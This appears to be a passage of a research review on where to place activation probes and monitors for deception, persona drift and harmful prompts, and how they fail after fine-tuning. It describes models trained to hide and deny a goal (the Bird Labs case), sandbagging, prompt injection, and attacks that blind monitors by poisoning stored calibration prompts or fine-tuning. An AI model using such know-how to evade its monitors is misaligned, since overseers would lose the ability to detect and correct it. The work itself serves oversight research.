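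Changing the strength of weight decay, which could in theory remove differences between personas, also had little effect on the slope. The largest difference for any pair of topics in the Qwen model was 0.13. This is a weak test of the theory because weight decay has little effect in a short run. Over the 128 training steps of the team's standard run, at a learning rate of 0.0001, even the strongest setting would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.1%.

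### Speaker roles

A fine-tuned model might also become worse at representing who is speaking. For example, its hidden states for user text and tool text might become more alike. Researchers can check for this with the role probes introduced earlier, which they train on identical text inside different role markers. For each token, a probe estimates the probability of each role, with the model's own reasoning treated as one of the roles.

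*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tests such probes on ordinary conversations, which were not part of their training data. In a gardening conversation with correct role markers, the average probability the probes assigned to text being reasoning was 85% for the actual reasoning of the open model gpt-oss-20b, 3% for the user's text, and 5% for the assistant's replies. The paper also found that writing style can outweigh the role markers from the early layers onward.

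*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026) used role probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model to study prompt injections, which are unwanted instructions in outside text such as emails. It reports two scores for each model. One compares the injections the model followed with 1,000 harmless inputs, and the other compares the injections it didn't follow with the same inputs. The researchers didn't fine-tune either model, so the scores don't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

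| Model | Injections the model followed | Injections the model didn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Each score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen injection as more like system text than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance. Injections that the models followed scored higher, which suggests that a model is more likely to obey outside text when it represents that text as having a system prompt's authority. The gap is much smaller for Gemma. The researchers had also rewritten some of the successful injections to be more effective, so wording may explain part of the gap.

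No published study appears to compare role probes on the same model before and after fine-tuning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* lists as an open question whether a defence changes a model's internal representations, which role probes could test. It is therefore unknown whether fine-tuning makes speaker roles more alike or moves any of them toward the assistant role.

The closest comparison concerns instructions and data instead of speaker roles. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) fitted probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish the tokens of an instruction from those of the text it applied to. It tested both the pretrained model and its own version fine-tuned to follow instructions. In both, the probes could reliably tell the two kinds of token apart only after several layers. Fine-tuning therefore didn't obviously merge the two groups, although a probe can remain accurate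 even if the distance between them shrinks.

Zverev and colleagues also fine-tuned two modified versions that marked data tokens before the first layer. One added a learned vector to each data token, and the other rotated the token's vector by a fixed amount. The probes started at 100% accuracy in both. In later layers, accuracy fell to about the ordinary model's level with the added vector, but stayed highest with the rotation. A distinction that is clearly marked in the input can therefore still fade in later layers, depending on how it is marked.

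*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.5-27B could identify who sent a message, before and after fine-tuning on conversations with misleading cues about the sender. Before fine-tuning, the model was always right about ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on new examples with the same kind of misleading cue from 0 to 100%, but improved it little or not at all on examples with a different kind.

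Edelman and colleagues also found that similar training shifted a small two-layer transformer's attention from the words of a message to the labels around it. Fine-tuning can therefore change the cues a model uses to identify speakers and make it more accurate. But this accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the roles are in the hidden states.

A direct test would fit new role probes to the original and fine-tuned models at every layer, using the same texts. The original probes could fail on the fine-tuned model if all the roles shifted in the same way, even if the distances between roles stayed the same. The test should also measure those distances relative to the spread within each role, and compare training that depends on the speaker's role with training that doesn't.

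## Which layers safety probes and monitors should read

If fine-tuning merges personas in a model's later layers, some monitors would get worse and others might improve. A deception probe should recognise a lie whether the model is playing the pirate or the doctor. Differences between personas make this harder, so the probe could benefit if training shrank them. A monitor for persona drift relies on those differences to warn developers when a model slips out of its default persona, so it could become less reliable.

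Deception probes and drift monitors may need to read different layers. A deception probe can read a layer where personas have merged, as long as lies and honest answers are still far apart there, but a drift monitor has to read a layer where the personas are still distinct.

### Why shrinkage alone doesn't blind a probe

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, then

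AUROC = Φ( gap / (√2 × spread) )

The gap is the difference between the two average scores, the spread is the standard deviation within each class, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The √2 appears because each comparison involves two scores, each with its own spread.

| Situation | Gap | Spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
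| Gap shrinks, spread shrinks more | 0.5 | 0.1 | nearly 1 |
| Only the gap shrinks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |

As in the earlier example of the pirate and the doctor, shrinkage harms a probe only if the gap shrinks faster than the spread. Both outcomes occurred in image classifiers. Probes could still tell airplanes from dogs when the two shared a label, but they got worse at recognising unfamiliar classes in the tunnel.

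A monitor in use also needs a threshold, and a fixed threshold can stop working if training shrinks the probe's scores. Suppose harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless cases and 37% of harmful ones. If training then lowers the harmful average to 0.5 and both standard deviations to 0.1, the probe ranks harmful cases above harmless ones almost perfectly, but the monitor catches none of them because their scores are all far below 2.33.

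### The best layer depends on the behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026) searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for signals of deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, such as a dam that might fail. At each layer, they computed the direction from the average hidden state without the behaviour to the average with it. They chose the earliest layer where this direction gave the highest AUROC on held-out parts of the training data, then trained five kinds of probe on that layer.

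| Behaviour | Chosen layer | Best AUROC on familiar data | Best AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.996 | 0.774 |

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. In their training data, a single phrase in the system prompt determined whether an answer counted as deceptive. But a sycophancy probe has to take into account both the model's reply and whether the user's claim is true, and a high-stakes prompt describes a whole situation.

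The deception direction had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so results on familiar data give little basis for choosing among these ten layers. The researchers tested new data only at layer 12. Another layer might have done better on the second new dataset, where the best probe reached only 0.706.

The design of the datasets suggests why the second new one was harder for the probe. Each training pair had one system prompt describing an honest assistant and one describing a deceptive assistant, both followed by an identical model response. The first new dataset also changed only the system prompt. In the second, the model played a character with a reason to lie, and only its answer differed between the honest and deceptive versions. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise a deceptive persona instead of a lie. If so, it is more like a drift monitor than its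 name suggests, and merging personas could make it less reliable.

The best layer for detecting a behaviour can also differ from the best layer for changing it. Bajwa and Poesio shifted the model's judgments about a conversation most by adding the sycophancy direction to the hidden states at layers 6 to 10, well before layer 19. A developer who chooses a monitor's layer by testing where a direction changes the model most could choose the wrong one.

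### Familiar data and new data

When a probe does worse on new data, the hidden states may still contain the information. Yoo and Skapars (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026) trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose this layer because an earlier study found that deception probes transferred best there. They applied the probe to two tests about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

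The role-play probe's AUROC was 0.87 on one insider-trading test, but only 0.71 on the other and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each test's own data reached 0.95, 0.94 and 0.87, so layer 15 contained the information, but the role-play probe was using the wrong directions.

Yoo and Skapars searched for better directions by splitting the role-play hidden states into 100 perpendicular directions and adding them to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved its score on the new test. The two weaker scores rose to about 0.93 for insider trading, using an average of 15 directions, and 0.83 for sandbagging, using an average of 14. This method needs labelled examples from the new test, so the results show what is possible rather than what a developer could expect on unfamiliar data.

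The same number of directions, chosen by how much the hidden states varied along them, did far worse on the two harder tests. A measure that depends only on variance, such as the participation ratio, is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor will work.

Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing directions without using the new tests. A language model read the examples at both ends of each direction, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Using the 19 highest-rated directions raised the weaker insider-trading score to 0.88 but the sandbagging score only to 0.66.

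### Persona differences as a signal

Persona differences can also help a deception probe. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) computed persona vectors at layer 14 of Llama 3.2-3B, halfway through the model, for eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact-checker), and the default assistant. They then found the three directions along which these vectors varied most and trained probes only on hidden states' positions along those directions.

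They tested these probes on five deception datasets, and did the same for sycophancy with other characters and datasets. For most pairs of datasets, a probe trained on one and tested on the other did better with the three persona directions than with the full hidden state. The gains were largest where ordinary probes transferred poorly, though some probes got worse on the dataset they were trained on.

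Such a probe needs the model's representations of honest and deceptive characters to stay distinct, but it can still work if those of pirates and doctors merge. An average distance over hundreds of characters can't show which personas have merged. Mahadik and Skapars did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether persona directions survive further training better than ordinary probe directions do.

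A different problem arises when the persona that would cause harm isn't active during a test. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found this problem in one of several experiments with hidden goals in *Telling FIBS*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to steer questions about computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, whenever the system prompt marked the user as a business customer, and to deny having this goal. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour for free users, much like the penalty Zhao and colleagues used to confine a behaviour to one prompt.

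When a business customer asked, the model denied the goal, and a probe detected the lie with an AUROC of 0.997. The probe caught 94% of these denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. The model also denied the goal to a free user, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the probe caught only 2% of the denials.

The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe's negative result for lying is correct, but a developer who tests only the free version would still miss the hidden behaviour. Reading a different layer might not help, because the information may be absent from the hidden states at every layer until the other persona is active.

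### One layer or several

*Telling FIBS* also gives the strongest results for probes that read several depths. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model says something that contradicts a fact established earlier. They recorded hidden states at six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of each model's depth and compared four probe designs:

- an average of linear probes, each trained on one layer
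- an average of small neural networks, each trained on one layer
- a classifier that combines the layers at each token and measures how the combined values vary together
- a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

The first two read a single token, while the others read the whole final exchange. The averages leave out layers whose probes fit the training data poorly.

The probes were tested on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret second one. After each step, the probe scored two prewritten answers to an inserted question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and one score was subtracted from the other. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena test and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run.

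On the larger models, the four designs were usually within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, an open model, where the average of linear probes reached 0.89 and the two designs that read many tokens reached 0.98. It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from combining layers, because those two designs also process more text.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) made a similar comparison on 20 pretrained models, using six datasets and up to a million labelled examples. One probe reads the last token at one layer, and the other reads every token at every layer. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the first probe has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352.

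The smaller probe approached its best performance with fewer examples, but the larger one overtook it on Qwen2.5 with many examples. A developer with a few hundred labeled examples may therefore be better off with one well-chosen layer. Like the comparison in *Telling FIBS*, this one changes the number of tokens as well as layers.

Combining probes from several layers should help more when their errors are less correlated. Suppose probes at two layers each have a gap of 2 and a spread of 1, which gives each an AUROC of 0.92. If their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores reduces the spread to 0.71 and raises the AUROC to 0.98. But each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives, so nearby layers probably make similar errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging raises the AUROC only to 0.93.

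The greater benefit of averaging may be that the probe still detects something when one part of the model changes. If fine-tuning removes the gap at one of these two layers, a probe that reads only that layer falls to chance, while the average still has an AUROC of about 0.77. The two layers should be far enough apart that the same change is unlikely to affect both.

### Probes trained before fine-tuning

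Developers often keep using a probe after the model has changed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and applied them to altered versions of those models. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, from 4 to 24.

After LoRA fine-tuning, the probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of model, probe, layer, type of training and random seed. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely without training it on new examples, caused a drop of that size in only 2%. The effect of fine-tuning depended on what the probe detected.

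| Probe | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 |
| High-stakes requests | 21% | −0.014 |
| Requests a model should refuse | 8% | −0.005 |

These rates include the quantized models, so they understate the risk from fine-tuning alone.

LoRA made probes worse at most layers, and when Duan fine-tuned models with four-bit weights, the damage was greatest in the middle layers. It did not build up toward the final layers, so the idea that compression grows with depth doesn't predict where an old probe will fail.

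Fine-tuning also preserved most of the information needed to separate the two classes, but along a different direction. Duan trained new probes on the fine-tuned models in 42 of these combinations, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If fine-tuning had brought the classes too close together relative to the spread within them, new linear probes should have done badly too.

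Fine-tuning can still make two classes harder for probes to separate. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares several ways to train models on human preferences, fitting new probes after each. After one method, ORPO, probes separated the two classes less well than in the original Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, even at the best layer. After another, DPO, the best layers in three models were close to the middle, at layers 13, 18 and 20.

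### When an old probe still works

Harmfulness probes can still work after a much larger change to the model than LoRA. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the original on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

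The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the same kind of prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A rotation of 35 degrees would leave about 82% of the separation along the old direction, because the separation shrinks with the cosine of the angle. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than this rule predicts. Part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts hardly vary, which need not affect a probe.

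This agrees with Duan's results where the two studies overlap, despite the apparent conflict. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Duan used the same prompts for the refusal probe, which was the most stable of the four. On another set of prompts, the surviving probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

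The tokens that a probe reads may explain more of the difference. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text, while Duan used the final token of a prompt with chat markers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares these positions for probes that detect a text's authorship. On the text's own tokens, old probes lost little after post-training at any depth. The gap divided by the spread fell by at most 0.15 on average across models. If it started at 2, as in the first row of the AUROC table, the AUROC would fall only from 0.92 to 0.90.

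At the last position, which determines the next word, even probes trained and tested on the same version of a model often did worse after post-training. This happened in the upper third of the layers in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. Post-training therefore seems to affect late layers most at this position. The drop in participation ratio in Qwen3-235B also appeared at the final prompt token of the last layer, so it may be a poor guide to what a monitor would find at earlier tokens.

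The stage of training also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports how training changed the direction of a probe that detects whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In two OLMo models, the direction before post-training differed from the later ones by about 34 and 44 degrees. The direction hardly changed after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between stages. Later fine-tuning still isn't safe to ignore, because Duan started from finished chat models and their probes often failed.

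### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A probe can become unusable after a model update even if its AUROC stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the models with newer public versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first set. In a second set, it doubled in two tests and fell by at least half in one.

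In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. The AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in the tests with such a change, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts moved together. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause this increase.

Developers can detect the problem without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of the resulting scores. This check caught 92% of the damaging changes across the layers of the first set, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. Choosing a new threshold from the stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1%.

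The repair gives attackers a new target, the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the monitor caught only 0.6 to 1.7% of harmful prompts. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can also lower the scores for one type of harm while leaving the rest almost unchanged. This was visible in tests on labelled examples of each type, but not in checks on harmless prompts or in overall AUROC.

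Another repair leaves the probe unchanged and maps the new hidden states back toward the old ones. Duan fitted such maps from unlabelled prompts and counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. All 111 damaged cases met this standard. But Shire and Kim found that one common way to fit the map left the false alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. Developers who use this repair still need to reset the probe's threshold.

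### What laboratories run

Companies mostly use probes as a first check that takes little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that begins with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and a human response. Some false alarms from the probes are tolerable because later stages examine what was flagged, but those stages may never see a case that the probes miss.

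Anthropic has also made monitors based on hidden states a priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less reliable guide. Anthropic already runs monitors that use tools to translate hidden states into text, but the team doesn't consider these reliable enough to be the main defence.

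*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared two designs that need little compute. Linear probes on intermediate layers matched a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra compute. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. This doesn't show that the final layer is the best place for a linear probe, because retraining lets that layer extract information that the original layer might have discarded.

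In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built a similar sequence into a single probe. It starts with a linear score and adds more complex terms only when that score is uncertain. They tested it at 16 layers in four models, and the extra terms improved accuracy on some types of harmful request by up to 10%. Such a probe might also recover persona information that a linear one misses.

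The choice of tokens can matter more than the choice of layer. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind found that linear probes trained on short prompts and averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. A few harmful sentences hardly affect an average over thousands of harmless tokens. A probe that used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 3%.

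### A procedure for choosing layers

No published study has tested a complete method for choosing layers that will survive fine-tuning. The results above support some steps of such a method directly and others only by inference.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the monitor should ignore personas or detect them | Inferred from what each monitor needs |
| Sweep every layer at the tokens the monitor will read | Direct: the best layer differed between behaviours |
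| Hold out whole datasets | Direct: scores on familiar data often overstated scores on new data |
| Hold out whole personas | Mostly inferred, with one direct example from the Bird Labs model |
| Hold out whole fine-tunes | Inferred from the failures of frozen probes |
| Combine several depths | Partly direct: such probes work well, but no comparison isolates the number of layers |
| Check the threshold and AUROC after each fine-tune | Direct: both can change |
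| Repeat the layer sweep after each fine-tune | Inferred: no study tracked the best layer through repeated fine-tuning |

For a deception probe, holding out the pirate persona means that none of the pirate's answers, honest or deceptive, appear in training. If the developer splits the pirate's answers randomly between training and test, the probe can learn how the pirate in particular lies, and the test won't reveal that it fails on the doctor. Developers can hold out fine-tunes in the same way. A developer could make several small fine-tuned copies of the model, for example on customer emails, code and medical advice, then choose the layers using two of them and test on the third.

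Averages over these tests can hide a serious failure, so a cautious developer would choose the layer with the best worst result. Suppose a sweep gives these AUROC values:

| Layer | Familiar data | New persona | New fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 18 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 31 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Layer 12 scores best on familiar data, but its score drops to 0.78 on a new persona. Layer 31 scores best on the new persona but fails after fine-tuning. Layer 18 never scores below 0.88, so it is the safest single choice. Because the developer has used these results to choose a layer, a final test should use personas and fine-tunes that were not in the sweep.

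A drift monitor needs a different sweep, with answers in other personas as the positive cases and answers in the default persona as the negative ones. Ideally, both sets use the same words so that the probe can't rely on vocabulary such as "matey". Holding out a persona tests whether the monitor can detect one it wasn't trained on. Middle layers are a reasonable place to start because replacing hidden states there had the largest effect on newly trained behaviour in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Layers in the final third are also worth including because they separated personas best in the models that Cintas and colleagues studied, but relying on the last layer alone would be risky.

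After each fine-tune, the developer should first rescore the stored harmless prompts, which takes the least work, and reset the threshold if necessary. The next step is to test the AUROC on labelled examples of every type of harm and every important persona. If the AUROC has fallen, the developer should train a new probe at the same layer. The direction has moved if the new probe works. If it fails too, the gap between harmful and harmless examples has shrunk relative to the spread at that layer, and the developer needs to look for the information at other depths or with a nonlinear probe.
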